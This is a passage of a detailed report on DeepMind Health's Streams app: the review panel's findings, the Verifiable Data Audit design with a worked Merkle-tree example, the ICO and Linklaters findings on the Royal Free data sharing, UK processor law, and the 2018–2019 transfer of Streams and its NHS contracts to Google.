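medConfidential was scathing about this. Its coordinator, Phil Booth, said that the reviewers had managed not to criticise DeepMind by avoiding "all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". He overstated the legal case, because the regulator had ruled against the hospital and not against DeepMind. His complaint about the scope was fair, though. The episode that had made people distrust DeepMind was the transfer of 1.6 million patients' records without their knowledge, and a reader who wanted an outsider's judgement on DeepMind's part in it would not have found one in the report.

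Access to DeepMind's staff and systems did not guarantee that panel members understood everything. Streams did not use AI, but Quartz reported that Burbidge misdescribed this at the press briefing for the report and that DeepMind had to correct the account.

The panel criticised DeepMind for doing too little to explain its links with Google to the public. DeepMind Health replied that the reviewers accepted no sharing had happened, and it repeated its commitment "never to link patient data to Google products or services". This version left out Google accounts, which the original promise had listed first. The omission was probably just loose drafting, but the company was replying to a complaint that it had been unclear.

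### The June 2018 report

By the time of the second report, news had broken that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of vast numbers of Facebook users. The panel thought people had become much more suspicious of large technology companies, and it looked more closely at who controlled DeepMind Health.

The review panel drew up 12 principles for DeepMind Health, or any other health technology company, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel assess it against them every year. The principles cover privacy, security, transparency, reasonable profits and the living wage. They do not cover separation from a parent company, so DeepMind Health could in theory have moved into Google and still satisfied all 12.

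In its chapter on DeepMind's business model, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel asked how well DeepMind Health could resist an order from Alphabet to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. The panel said that the law would still apply, but that much of its own work concerned steps that went beyond the law, and it asked whether the company could stop taking them.

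The panel then considered the statement on DeepMind's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". Some readers might take this to mean that DeepMind Health would use only non-Google cloud services. But its mammography project, which trained software to find breast cancer in X-rays, was going to use a Google cloud service. The panel warned that some people might think DeepMind was already breaking its promise.

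The images in that project came from a research database, initially from about 7,500 women, and the database's owners had already removed anything that could identify the women. Google's health AI researchers were partners in the work. DeepMind had kept its word if "patient data" means identifiable records, but if the term includes scans without names, it is hard to see how these were not connected to a Google service. The panel didn't object to Google's cloud, which it considered very secure, but it asked DeepMind to say in simple language what the sentence meant.

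Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) reported more broadly that DeepMind "does store and process data in Google's data centers". The panel's only example was mammography, and the Streams records were on DeepMind's own servers.

The panel made three recommendations on the business model. DeepMind Health should be open about how it meant to make money. It should specify how it would work with the rest of Alphabet and "what data could ever be transferred to them". And it should look for ways to make its public commitments, including those that were not legally binding, reliable even if its leadership changed or its owners decided differently.

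Huppert was blunter in an interview with Bloomberg. Suleyman had given assurances that DeepMind was independent of Alphabet and Google on data sharing. Huppert said DeepMind was doing "an excellent job overall", but needed to make those assurances binding and public. Otherwise, people could not be sure that the independence would continue if Suleyman left.

Dominic King, the surgeon who helped lead DeepMind's health work, replied to the reviewers in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He said the company was still developing its business model, and he promised to explore ways of making clear the "binding legal frameworks" behind its NHS partnerships. He pointed out that the hospitals controlled the data and that DeepMind could use it only on their instructions, and he said the company would keep publishing its contracts.

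King's reply did not answer the recommendation, because he described legally binding commitments when the panel had asked about non-binding ones. He did not say which data could go to Alphabet or what "connected" meant, and he offered no way to protect the promise from a new boss or a decision by the owners. He may have thought the contracts made the question unnecessary, but they did not prevent Google from taking over as the contractor if the hospital agreed. Five months later, DeepMind announced that Streams was moving to Google.

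### What the members could not see

DeepMind's Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the panel had "full access", and the panel said in its first report that DeepMind had been very open.

In April 2019, as the panel was being disbanded, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that members had questioned how much information they were getting, how much power their recommendations had, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Engadget's summary of the story, *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, did not say which members had complained or what information they had wanted.

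Huppert's retrospective suggests how both accounts could be true. He wrote that the reviewers had a right to information about DeepMind Health but could not learn what was happening "at the Alphabet level", because that required confidentiality agreements, which they had not signed. Their freedom to speak made the panel credible, but it also excluded them from Alphabet's decisions about DeepMind Health's future. If anyone at Alphabet was already discussing the move to Google in June 2018, the panel could not have been told.

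Confidentiality agreements would not have solved this for patients. Panel members might have heard about the plan and argued against it in private, but they could not have warned the public. It would have been better to require Alphabet to tell the panel about any change affecting patient data and let the panel publish its view before the change took effect, but DeepMind could not have imposed that on its owner.

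Huppert called the panel an excellent experiment with mixed results. He thought it had improved DeepMind Health but had not shown that the company was trustworthy, partly because the panel did not last long enough for people to get used to it. He also wondered why the public should have trusted the reviewers to act on its behalf. The research side of DeepMind Health went back to DeepMind and the applied side went to Google Health, and neither kept anything like the panel.

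### How Verifiable Data Audit would have worked

DeepMind announced Verifiable Data Audit in March 2017, while the regulator was still investigating the Royal Free. According to *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017), the aim was to let hospitals check in real time what DeepMind was doing with their records. Ben Laurie was a security engineer who had helped develop the underlying technique at Google.

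DeepMind already logged each time its systems received or handled patient data, but whoever runs the computer can usually edit an ordinary log. DeepMind planned to fix this in several steps.

1. Each time a person or a program used a piece of data, the system would add an entry to a ledger saying what had been used and why. One entry might record that the system had checked a blood test against the NHS kidney algorithm.
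2. The ledger would be append-only, meaning that the system could add entries but never change or remove them.
3. The system would compute a cryptographic hash of each entry. A hash is a short code that a formula produces from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody can in practice find different data with a matching code.
4. It would then combine the hashes in pairs, and combine the results in pairs again, until a single hash remained at the top. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree.
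5. Staff at the hospital would use an online interface to search the ledger and set alarms for unusual activity.

DeepMind compared the ledger to a blockchain, the shared record behind Bitcoin. Strangers on a blockchain use heavy computation to agree on one version of the record, but DeepMind's ledger didn't need this because a hospital or a national body could check it.

### A worked example

Suppose a log has four entries. Entry 2 records that a program opened a patient's history for research, a use the hospital had not approved. Someone at the company later changes "research" to "direct care".

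Real hashes are very long numbers, so take a toy version in which each entry has a two-digit code. To combine two codes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. The codes for entries 1 and 2 are 27 and 64, which gives 81 + 448 = 529, or 29. The edit changes entry 2's code from 64 to 52, and the change works its way up the tree:

| | Original log | After the edit |
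|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Entry 2 | 64 | 52 |
| Entry 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Entry 4 | 88 | 88 |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 29 | 45 |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | 61 | 61 |
| Top of the tree | 14 | 62 |

If the hospital wrote down 14 before the edit, it can recalculate the tree, get 62, and know that someone tampered with the log. It does not have to keep its own copy of the entries.

Each new entry in the log also changes the top hash. Suppose a genuine fifth entry has the code 33. The new top hash combines the old one, 14, with this code: 3 × 14 + 7 × 33 = 273, which is shortened to 73. The hospital can repeat this calculation with the 14 it saved to confirm that the longer log still contains the old one unchanged. If someone had altered entry 2 first, the new top hash would be 17, and the company could not show how to calculate it from 14.

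Checking one entry is quick as well. To confirm that the original entry 2 is in the log, the hospital needs only that entry and the codes 27 and 61, from which it can work up to 14. In a log of a million entries, it would need about 20 codes.

All of this depends on the hospital having saved the earlier top hash. Otherwise, an operator could alter an entry and recalculate the whole tree without being detected, according to Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*. Certificate Transparency is a scheme that uses such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. The company could also show one log to the hospital and another to the regulator, but they would find out when they compared top hashes.

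### What the log could not do

The hospital could have proved that nobody had altered an entry, but not that every use of the data had an entry. A program that copied the records without writing to the ledger would leave the tree intact. Suleyman and Laurie admitted that the concept "falls apart" if this can happen, and proposed closing the gap with mathematical proofs about the software and expert audits of the code and the data centre. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar system, designed at University College London for medical and phone records, and also lists unlogged access among the threats.

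Someone could also falsely enter "direct care" as the reason for an access, and the tree would preserve that entry unchanged. Hicks and colleagues point out that a computer cannot reliably decide whether opening a medical record was in the patient's interests. Organisations therefore usually allow the access, record it and have someone check it afterwards. The log does not block access by itself, but these checks can deter abuse if the auditor is likely to catch it and the punishment is harsh.

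A promise that something will *never* happen is also harder to check with a log. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015), the Google paper behind the technique, says that proving an entry is present in a log is efficient but proving one is absent is impractical. To confirm that no entry showed a transfer to Google, an auditor would have to go through the whole log. A hospital could do that, though it is more work than checking a single hash, or DeepMind could have added an index that makes absences easier to prove.

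Even a perfect log would not have kept the records away from Google. If the hospital approved Google as its new contractor, the log would record Google's use of them as approved. Suleyman and Laurie wrote that what mattered was "not just where the data is stored" but what people did with it. That is a sensible view of privacy, but it doesn't address who holds the records.

The log could have given hospitals limited protection after a change of owner. A hospital that had saved the log's top hashes while DeepMind ran it could have checked that Google had not altered the entries from that period. But Google could have stopped keeping the log unless a contract required it to continue.

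### Whether DeepMind ever used it

DeepMind planned to use Trillian, an open-source program for running such logs. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* reports that Trillian launched in 2016 and that website certificate logs and other systems have adopted it. The core technology worked, and the hard part was connecting it to a hospital's records without leaving gaps in the log.

In July 2017 DeepMind Health said it would take the first steps later that year, starting with logs of every time a person or machine accessed patient data. It also promised reports for the hospitals and some progress on proving that the logs were complete. In June 2018 the company told the panel it was still developing the technology, and King wrote that DeepMind was "continuing to build" it.

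No public report describes a hospital ever using it. *DeepMind Health*, an account by Projects by IF, a design firm that worked on the project, describes paper mock-ups, a fictional screen for auditors and a "speculative" technical architecture. It says that none of the firm's work involved patient records or live data. The part of the firm's work that reached hospitals was a device that read NHS identity cards so doctors could log in to Streams.

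medConfidential, one of DeepMind's fiercest critics, wanted the audit system to succeed. In October 2017 it told the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, that the project was "vital for AI safety at scale" (medConfidential, 2017). The Royal Free could inspect DeepMind's ordinary access logs, but the public has never seen a DeepMind log that an outsider could check for tampering.

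## What the regulators and the outside audit found

The ICO was asking the Royal Free about its records within two weeks of *New Scientist*'s story. Caldicott (2016), the National Data Guardian, wrote to the hospital's chief executive on 12 May and mentioned that the ICO had already contacted him. According to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind Health must be transparent to gain public trust, review finds*, the ICO opened its investigation that month after complaints from the public. The campaign group medConfidential complained to both the ICO and the National Data Guardian in June.

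The investigation lasted more than a year. The National Data Guardian's *Request for information about Royal Free's work with DeepMind* records that someone asked in December 2016 to see her letters about the case, and that her office withheld them until the ICO had finished.

The ICO investigated whether the hospital had broken the law by giving DeepMind patient records to test Streams in late 2015 and 2016. Quartz's *A leaked letter is battering DeepMind's arguments* reports that the investigation did not cover the November 2016 contracts or the live use of the app. The ICO was therefore ruling on an agreement the parties had already replaced.

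### The National Data Guardian's advice

Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, reached a view well before the ICO did. On 12 October 2016 she wrote to Elizabeth Denham, the new Information Commissioner, and set out what her advisory panel thought had gone wrong (*The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind*, 2016).

The hospital had justified the transfer by implied consent for direct care, but it had also told her that clinicians were not yet using Streams and that it had only tested a prototype on a small scale. Her main argument was that an app no clinician was using could not be providing care, so implied consent did not apply.

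She also complained that the hospital had not done enough to tell patients or let them object, and that it should have assessed the privacy risks at the start. Despite the hospital's assurances in July, she thought its contract contained elements of an agreement between two controllers, and so lacked some of the controls that a contract with a processor needs. The contract also did not cover blood test results from GPs, who were the controllers of that data. She thought the app was a medical device and that the hospital should not deploy it until it met the rules for one.

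Caldicott also wanted to suggest that the hospital consider taking the records back from DeepMind and suspending the monthly updates. This is the most drastic remedy either office is known to have raised. A month later the hospital signed its new contracts, and DeepMind kept the records, except for the older ones the hospital told it to delete.

Her post had no statutory powers at the time, and she did not want to prejudice the ICO's work, so she consulted Denham before giving the hospital her conclusions. She wrote to the hospital in December, copying the ICO and DeepMind, and again in February 2017. In the February letter, which leaked, she said that any part Streams had played in care during testing was "limited and secondary" to the purpose of the transfer. medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017) says that within 72 hours of receiving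 this letter the hospital issued a press release praising the app, without mentioning Google.

### The July 2017 ruling

On 3 July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. The Act had eight principles, and Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* lists the four that the hospital breached:

- **Principle one, fair and lawful processing.** The ICO was not satisfied that the hospital had a legal basis for using the records in testing. It also found that patients would not reasonably have expected this use.
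- **Principle three, data that is adequate, relevant and not excessive.** The hospital had not persuaded the ICO that it needed to hand over 1.6 million records to test an app.
- **Principle six, respect for people's rights.** The Act gave people some rights to object to the use of their data, which they could hardly exercise over a transfer they had never heard of.
- **Principle seven, technical and organisational controls.** This includes having a proper contract with any data processor. Suleyman and King conceded on the day of the ruling that the 2015 agreement "could have been much more detailed".

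Denham thought all of this had been avoidable. In *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, an ICO blog post published with the ruling, she pointed out that the hospital carried out a privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had the data.

The hospital signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials, and to set out how it would respect its duty of confidence to patients in those trials. It also agreed to complete a privacy impact assessment that included specific steps on transparency, and to commission an audit, share the results with the ICO and let the Commissioner publish them if she chose.

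The ICO did not fine the hospital. Under the 1998 Act it could issue a fine only for a serious breach that was likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* found it hard to see how this case could have met that test. That seems right. Some patients were surely upset to learn where their records had gone, but nobody had lost the records or published them. A fine would also have taken money from an NHS hospital to punish it for sharing its own patients' records.

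The ruling did not undo the transfer either. The hospital could keep using Streams while it corrected its paperwork, and DeepMind could continue to hold the records.

DeepMind faced no sanction because the ICO treated it as a processor. In *Restoring Trust into the NHS*, a legal analysis of Streams, Basu and Guinchard (2020) quote ICO guidance that processors were generally "not directly subject to the Act".

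Suleyman and King welcomed the ICO's decision and were more self-critical than they needed to be, since it had not ruled against them. In a post that did not mention Google, they wrote that DeepMind had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians and had neglected what patients and the public might think of it: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

### The Linklaters audit

The Royal Free hired Linklaters for the audit and published the report in June 2018. The ICO had announced that the hospital would commission "an audit of the trial", but Dominic King of DeepMind described it as an audit of the hospital's *current* arrangements with the company. Linklaters' terms were closer to King's version. According to medConfidential, which gave page references, the report excluded any "historical review" of issues from before the firm's appointment. It also left open whether the hospital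 had been justified in collecting 1.6 million records.

Linklaters could therefore say little in its audit about the events that had caused the trouble. It did conclude that, in general, using confidential patient information to test an app is lawful if it is "genuinely necessary for that purpose". It also concluded that the hospital had not breached its duty of confidence by operating Streams.

At the time of its audit, Linklaters found that the hospital's use of Streams was lawful and saw no reason to doubt the security of the records. It also found that DeepMind used the records only for Streams and could not use them for anything else. This finding is the best outside evidence that the contracts limited the company. It carries more weight than the review panel's parenthetical remark a year earlier, because Linklaters, a law firm, had set out to examine the arrangements and published its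 report.

King listed three recommendations that concerned DeepMind:

- The contract should require DeepMind to warn the hospital about unlawful instructions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, already put this duty on processors, so the amendment mostly copied the law into the contract.
- DeepMind should continue to review and audit what its staff did when they used their remote access to the systems.
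- The hospital should end the January 2016 memorandum, which King agreed was no longer relevant to DeepMind's work. Ending it changed little in law, but it did remove the written evidence that the two sides still wanted to do much more with the data.

medConfidential was most persuasive on the question of why DeepMind needed a copy of everyone's records. Linklaters accepted that the hospital could not predict who would develop a kidney injury, and that its systems could not supply a patient's history at the moment a doctor needed it. So DeepMind held the histories of all patients in advance. The campaigners noticed that elsewhere in the report Linklaters described this limitation as temporary, and they asked whether the hospital would delete the surplus once its systems improved. (They also said DeepMind held eight years of data, which is probably about double the real figure, judging by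 the later court evidence on deletions.)

The copy also mattered for the promise to keep patient data from Google. Because the hospital's computers could not answer one query at a time, a new owner of Streams could take over a large store of records, not just an app and a connection to the hospital.

The ICO's deputy commissioner, Steve Wood, responded to the report by saying that the ICO could not endorse a third party's audit. He reserved its position on the duty of confidence and said that it was taking legal advice and might require further action.

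### Whose view decides a breach of confidence

Linklaters argued that a disclosure does not breach confidence if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. It relied heavily on *Source Informatics*, a case about a company that wanted to buy information from pharmacists about what doctors were prescribing, with the patients' names removed. The Department of Health thought this would breach confidence, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because it would not trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience.

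In August 2018 Denham heard that Caldicott was uneasy and wrote to ask for her opinion (*Common law duty of confidentiality*, Denham, 2018). Caldicott's reply was a thorough rejection (National Data Guardian, 2018). She noted that only the courts could rule on the question, then gave several reasons for judging a disclosure from the patient's point of view.

Her first reasons were legal. *Source Informatics* concerned anonymised data, whereas DeepMind had received names and addresses. The courts had also decided the case before the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force, and a senior judge had since described confidence cases of that age as "largely of historic interest only". When the model Naomi Campbell later sued a newspaper for reporting on her treatment for drug addiction, Lord Hope said that a court should put itself in the shoes of a reasonable person who needs the treatment.

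She also objected on policy grounds to a test based on the clinician's conscience, because it would take medicine back towards making decisions on patients' behalf. Professional guidance already told doctors to consider what their patients would expect, and she had long argued that there should be "no surprises" about who had seen a patient's records.

The two tests can easily give opposite answers. Suppose a kidney specialist in 2015 passes on the records of a woman who broke her wrist two years earlier. The specialist believes the app will save lives, knows the data is secure, and has a clear conscience. The woman learns from a magazine that a company owned by Google has her address and medical history. This is probably a breach on Caldicott's test but not on Linklaters'.

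Linklaters' conscience test depends on whether the people who want to share the data feel comfortable sharing it, and in this case they did. The approach still has some merit, because the law of confidence grew out of equity, a body of rules under which judges have traditionally considered whether a person's conscience was bound. Patients' expectations are also hard to establish, since few people know which companies run their hospital's computers, and a strict test based on those expectations might make it unlawful to use some ordinary IT suppliers. Caldicott herself agreed that there was little case law on the limits of implied consent.

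Caldicott disagreed with two more of the audit's arguments. Linklaters treated testing as part of direct care because the eventual purpose of testing was to provide care, but she repeated that testing is separate from use. Linklaters also thought a breach of confidence required some detriment to the patient, whereas she thought interfering with a reasonable expectation of privacy was enough.

Neither side spelled out what this argument meant for DeepMind's promise. A company's public statements hardly matter if the test is a clinician's conscience, but they might matter a great deal if the test is patients' expectations, because the statements are part of what patients have heard. Someone who had been told that her records would never be linked to Google could reasonably expect that, and an unannounced link could have been a breach of confidence. The promise might then have had some legal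 force without being a contract.

That protection would have been fragile, because patients' expectations can change. Caldicott advised that the more unexpected or controversial a use of data is, the more an organisation must do to make patients expect it. A hospital could follow that advice by putting up posters and writing to patients to tell them that Google was now involved. Patients who disliked this could object if the hospital let them, but they could no longer argue that the use was unexpected.

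### The closure in July 2019

The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) explains why it closed the case that month. The hospital had completed every action in the undertaking, carried out a new impact assessment and improved the information it gave patients. The ICO had "no further outstanding concerns" about the current processing of personal data in Streams. It also warned hospitals about their paperwork for the coming move to Google.

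The ICO agreed with Caldicott on confidence, finding Linklaters' focus on the clinician's conscience "inconsistent with current accepted thinking". But it also said that the common law was outside its remit, and promised to work with other bodies on better guidance. Its position on remit is a little awkward, because Denham had written to Caldicott a year earlier that data processing is lawful only if it respects any applicable duty of confidence. The ICO could still close the case because the dispute was about testing, which was over, and its conclusion was about current use.

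The ICO also appears to have changed its mind about how much data testing required. In 2017 the hospital had not persuaded it that 1.6 million records were needed. In 2019 it accepted that the hospital had shown that "large volumes of data" were necessary during clinical testing to keep patients safe. The ICO did not explain in its statement what new evidence the hospital had supplied, and according to medConfidential the audit had not provided any.

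Basu and Guinchard were surprised that the ICO was satisfied. Under the GDPR, a hospital needs two separate justifications to use health data: one from the list that covers all personal data (Article 6), and one from a stricter list for sensitive data (Article 9). They found several faults:

- For emergencies, the Royal Free cited patients' "vital interests" from the first list but not the matching entry in the second.
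- Linklaters justified testing under the entry for medical care, which in their view covers only the treatment of patients.
- Linklaters asked whether the processing was "reasonably necessary", a lower standard than the ICO's guidance required.
- For its extension of Streams to Barnet Hospital, the Royal Free reported 1.97 million records for 1.33 million patients and did not explain the difference.

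The first of these is close to a clerical error, which the hospital could have fixed by citing another paragraph. The comparison with other hospitals is more serious. Yeovil and Taunton, two trusts in Somerset that also signed up for Streams, planned to send DeepMind only clinically relevant data. Streams did not learn from the data, so it had no technical need for a large dataset. If two hospitals thought they could manage with less, the Royal Free's claim to need everything looks weak. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because neither Yeovil nor Taunton used the app on its wards, so nobody found out whether the smaller selection would have been enough.

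### What nobody investigated

The ICO investigated what the hospital had done with its patients' data. DeepMind's promise about Google concerned future conduct, and the ICO never ruled on whether it could bind anyone.

The ICO would have found it hard to enforce DeepMind's promise under the Data Protection Act 1998. Misleading patients about what will happen to their data can make processing unfair, so breaking the promise could in principle have breached the Act's first principle, which required fair processing. But that duty fell on the hospital, as data controller, and not on DeepMind, which had made the promise.

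In May 2016, after the first version of the promise but before his commitment to the NHS, Suleyman told the *Guardian* that DeepMind could draw on Google's secure infrastructure because "we're such a core part of Google". medConfidential reprinted the remark on the day of the ruling. Suleyman was trying to reassure people about security, and the records were on DeepMind's own servers. Still, he was telling people that the data was safe because DeepMind was part of Google, and also that the data would have nothing to do with Google.

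The audit came closer to addressing the promise when it confirmed that use of the data was limited to Streams. But the hospital's summary of the audit, as first published, did not mention Google or consider what would happen if DeepMind stopped being the contractor, which was the main question five months later.

### What UK law now requires of processors

The law on processors is much stricter than it was when DeepMind made its promise. The GDPR, and the version of it the UK kept after leaving the EU, put duties directly on processors. Article 28 requires a written contract under which the processor acts only on the controller's documented instructions, deletes or returns the data at the end, and submits to audits. The processor must also keep the data secure and help the controller with impact assessments and data breaches. Because of these duties, Basu and Guinchard call processors "auxiliary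 custodians". People can claim compensation from a processor that violates its own duties or the controller's lawful instructions.

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by deciding for itself why and how to use the data counts as a controller for that use. The old law only implied this. A company that matched hospital records to its users' accounts for its own benefit would therefore be liable as a controller, and the penalties are now far larger.

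The maximum fine used to be £500,000. It is now £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules specific to processors. For breaking the basic principles, including the need for a lawful basis, it is £17.5 million or 4%, whichever is higher. The regulator can count the turnover of the whole corporate group. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was about $350 billion, so 4% would be about $14 billion.

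A fine of that size is unlikely, but the ICO does now fine processors. In March 2025 it fined Advanced, which supplies software to the NHS, £3.07 million over security failings that had let hackers take the data of about 79,000 people. This was its first fine on a processor under the new law. In 2017 it could not have fined an NHS supplier in the same position.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change Article 28 or these maximum fines. Its most relevant change expands the regulator's powers of investigation. The regulator can now summon people to interviews and require a controller or processor to pay for an approved expert's report on a subject the regulator specifies. The Royal Free audit was instead required by an undertaking, and the hospital's lawyers did not review the period that had prompted it. Under the new power, the regulator could have required a review of that period.

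The 2025 Act also defines "scientific research" to include commercial research, which gives hospitals and companies a clearer route to using records to develop products. Most of this was already in the GDPR's explanatory text, and the duty of confidence still applies to identifiable records.

Today's rules would help with one part of the Google promise that the old law barely covered. A processor now needs the controller's written authorisation to pass data to a subcontractor, so DeepMind would need a hospital's permission to put its records on Google's cloud. But the hospital can give that permission in general terms, and the processor then only has to tell it about each new subcontractor and give it a chance to object.

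Article 28 does not restrict who may own a processor. A processor that changes owners keeps its contracts and duties, and the law does not require it to ask the hospital first. When the work moves to a different company, the hospital has to sign a new contract. If it does, and the new company follows the hospital's instructions, the regulator has no breach to investigate.

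## The transfer of Streams to Google

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its Streams team was moving to Google. Over the next ten months, five of DeepMind's six NHS partners moved their contracts to Google.

### The announcement of November 2018

Mustafa Suleyman, who had made the promise about Google, was one of the three people who signed the announcement of 13 November. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) called the move a "major milestone". They wrote that DeepMind had joined Google in 2014 partly to use Google's experience of building products for billions of people, and that Streams, a hospital app, was the latest example. Their other examples were data centre efficiency, Android battery life and text-to-speech, all areas in which DeepMind had improved Google's own products and operations. They did not mention the promise.

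They also planned to turn the app into "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere". This was a big change for Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, which had told patients in 2016 that its agreement did not allow DeepMind to use AI.

Most of the health staff went to Google. BloombergQuint's *Google Merges DeepMind Health App With Other AI Efforts* reported that the Streams team would transfer, along with the employees who were evaluating algorithms in clinics. Telecare Aware's *UK's DeepMind loses Streams, health projects to Google Health* reported that about 100 people would transfer and stay in London under King. DeepMind was to keep the pure research, including its work on eye disease and breast cancer, according to The Verge's *Privacy advocates sound the alarm after Google grabs DeepMind UK health app* (2018).

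That division did not last. On 18 September 2019, DeepMind (2019) announced that the health team had joined Google. The research partnerships with Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals were moving too.

King answered critics the day after the first announcement, telling Computer Weekly (*DeepMind won't share patient data with Google 'at this stage'*) and others that "at this stage" the contracts had not moved to Google and DeepMind had not changed where it stored the data. He said nothing would change until hospitals consented and carried out "any necessary engagement, including with patients". Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would "at no stage" be linked with Google. King accurately described the present, but Suleyman had made a commitment about the future.

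DeepMind was firmer with CNBC, saying it still would not share health information with Google, according to HMT Mag's *Health privacy advocates worry DeepMind will break its promise*. Ten months later, a Google company was processing the records of the Royal Free's patients. When *The Independent* asked Google whether it would have access to NHS records, Google declined to comment (*Google takeover of NHS-linked health app is 'totally unacceptable', privacy lawyer says*).

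National bodies left the decision to the hospitals. The Department of Health and Social Care told ITPro, for its article *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*, that any company using patient data had to comply with strict laws and that the department supported projects that safeguarded the data. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, declined to comment.

### The end of the review panel

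DeepMind also decided to disband the Independent Review Panel. Five months earlier, the panel had urged DeepMind to find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

TechCrunch asked whether Google would appoint its own reviewers. A spokesperson replied that the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity", and that such a structure was unlikely to be suitable now that Streams was joining a global effort.

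This was a weak reason, because every hospital with a Streams contract was British and a British panel would have suited the app. If Google wanted to take the app abroad, it could have added reviewers from other countries. A more convincing explanation is that nobody at Google had promised to keep the panel. DeepMind had set it up voluntarily, and the hospitals' consent to the transfer did not depend on it.

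Google did create an outside council on AI ethics in spring 2019, but its remit was much wider than health. Google cancelled it less than two weeks later, after anger over some of the appointments (Farquhar, 2019).

*The Independent* confused the panel with an ethics board that Google had reportedly agreed to set up when it bought DeepMind in 2014. The public has learned very little about that board, and there is no sign that it had any say over Streams.

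### What the hospitals could refuse

The Royal Free's assurance to Digital Health that nothing would change without its consent was accurate. A contract could move to Google by novation, in which Google would take DeepMind's place, normally on the existing terms. Alternatively, the hospital could sign a new contract with Google and negotiate any of the terms. Either route needed the signature of the hospital concerned. However, DeepMind could move its engineers to Google without any hospital's consent.

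If a hospital had refused to sign, its contract with DeepMind would have continued and DeepMind would still have owed it a working app, but the people who ran the app would have been at Google. DeepMind could have built a new team, which seems unlikely for an app it had just given away. It could have hired Google as a subcontractor, but that would have needed the hospital's authorisation and would have involved Google anyway. Or it could have stopped providing the app. The hospital could then have claimed damages, probably the cost of a replacement, but these would have been little help to doctors who needed blood results that day.

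By September 2019, Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust had told patients that DeepMind no longer supported Streams and that the trust had transferred its agreement so it could keep using the app.

Refusing would have had other costs:

- Nurses at the Royal Free reported that Streams saved them about two hours a day, according to Royal Free London.
- DeepMind was providing the app essentially free for the first five years, TechCrunch reported, so any replacement would probably have cost more.
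- The contracts also covered an interface that would let other apps read the hospital's records. DeepMind's review panel had warned that bundling this with Streams could give the company "excessive monopoly power". A hospital that had connected other apps to it would have lost more than a kidney alert by leaving.
- Sam Smith of the campaign group medConfidential told The Verge that hospitals could use break clauses to get out, though leaving would have embarrassed both the NHS and DeepMind and might have stymied future projects.

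Imperial could have refused much more easily. In November 2018 the Royal Free was the only hospital using Streams with patients. Imperial began rolling it out in January 2019, two months after DeepMind announced that the app was going to Google. If it had paused then, its clinicians would not have lost a tool they were already using. By September they were using the app to check test results at the bedside. Imperial may have judged that the benefits were worth it, but it gave up most of its bargaining power by starting before the new terms were settled.

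The hospitals had some bargaining power, because Google needed their signatures and wanted to avoid a public row. They could have asked for an explicit ban on linking records to Google accounts, or for a new review panel. Their public statements mentioned no such concession.

Patients could not veto the transfer. Farquhar reported that Royal Free patients could opt out of having their data in Streams by contacting the trust. In 2016, however, Imperial had answered the question "Can I opt out?" in its FAQ by saying that mobile apps would become an "unavoidable" part of care (Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust).

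### What the regulator asked for

In the July 2019 statement that closed its Royal Free case, the ICO told every hospital using Streams to have the right legal documents in place before the app moved to Google. It also said hospitals had to reduce the risks through measures "beyond contractual obligations" and Google Health's own legal duties, and document how they had done so. It gave audits and reports as examples (ICO).

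The ICO gave hospitals good advice when it told them not to rely on the contracts and the law alone. A contract gives the hospital a remedy if Google misuses the data, but only if the hospital finds out. The advice also undercut the company's public position. A DeepMind spokesperson had answered critics by pointing to contracts, data protection law, and strict audit and access controls.

Imperial carried out a full data protection impact assessment before transferring its agreement to Google. University College London Hospitals said its systems would automatically log and audit access to its research data. The Royal Free said it would meet data protection law and the highest standards of security. None of them announced an outside audit of Google Health like the one Linklaters carried out on Streams under DeepMind.

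The ICO did not ask hospitals to publish their documentation, and outsiders soon had access to less documentation than before. DeepMind had published its contracts in 2016, but a month after the transfer, Farquhar wrote that the contracts with Google Health remained unpublished, and quoted David Maguire of the King's Fund, a health policy think tank, who said this created "an unnecessary uncertainty". In June 2018 King had promised that DeepMind would keep publishing its contracts, but he was speaking for DeepMind.

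### Which hospitals signed

Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) collected the hospitals' statements two days after the transfer.

| Trust | Work with DeepMind | Decision in September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Free London | Streams, in use | Replaced its agreements with new ones |
| Imperial College Healthcare | Streams, in use | Transferred its agreement |
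| Taunton and Somerset | Streams, stopped after a 2018 pilot | Novated its agreement, with two years left |
| Yeovil District Hospital | Streams, under evaluation | Did not transfer; contract ended |
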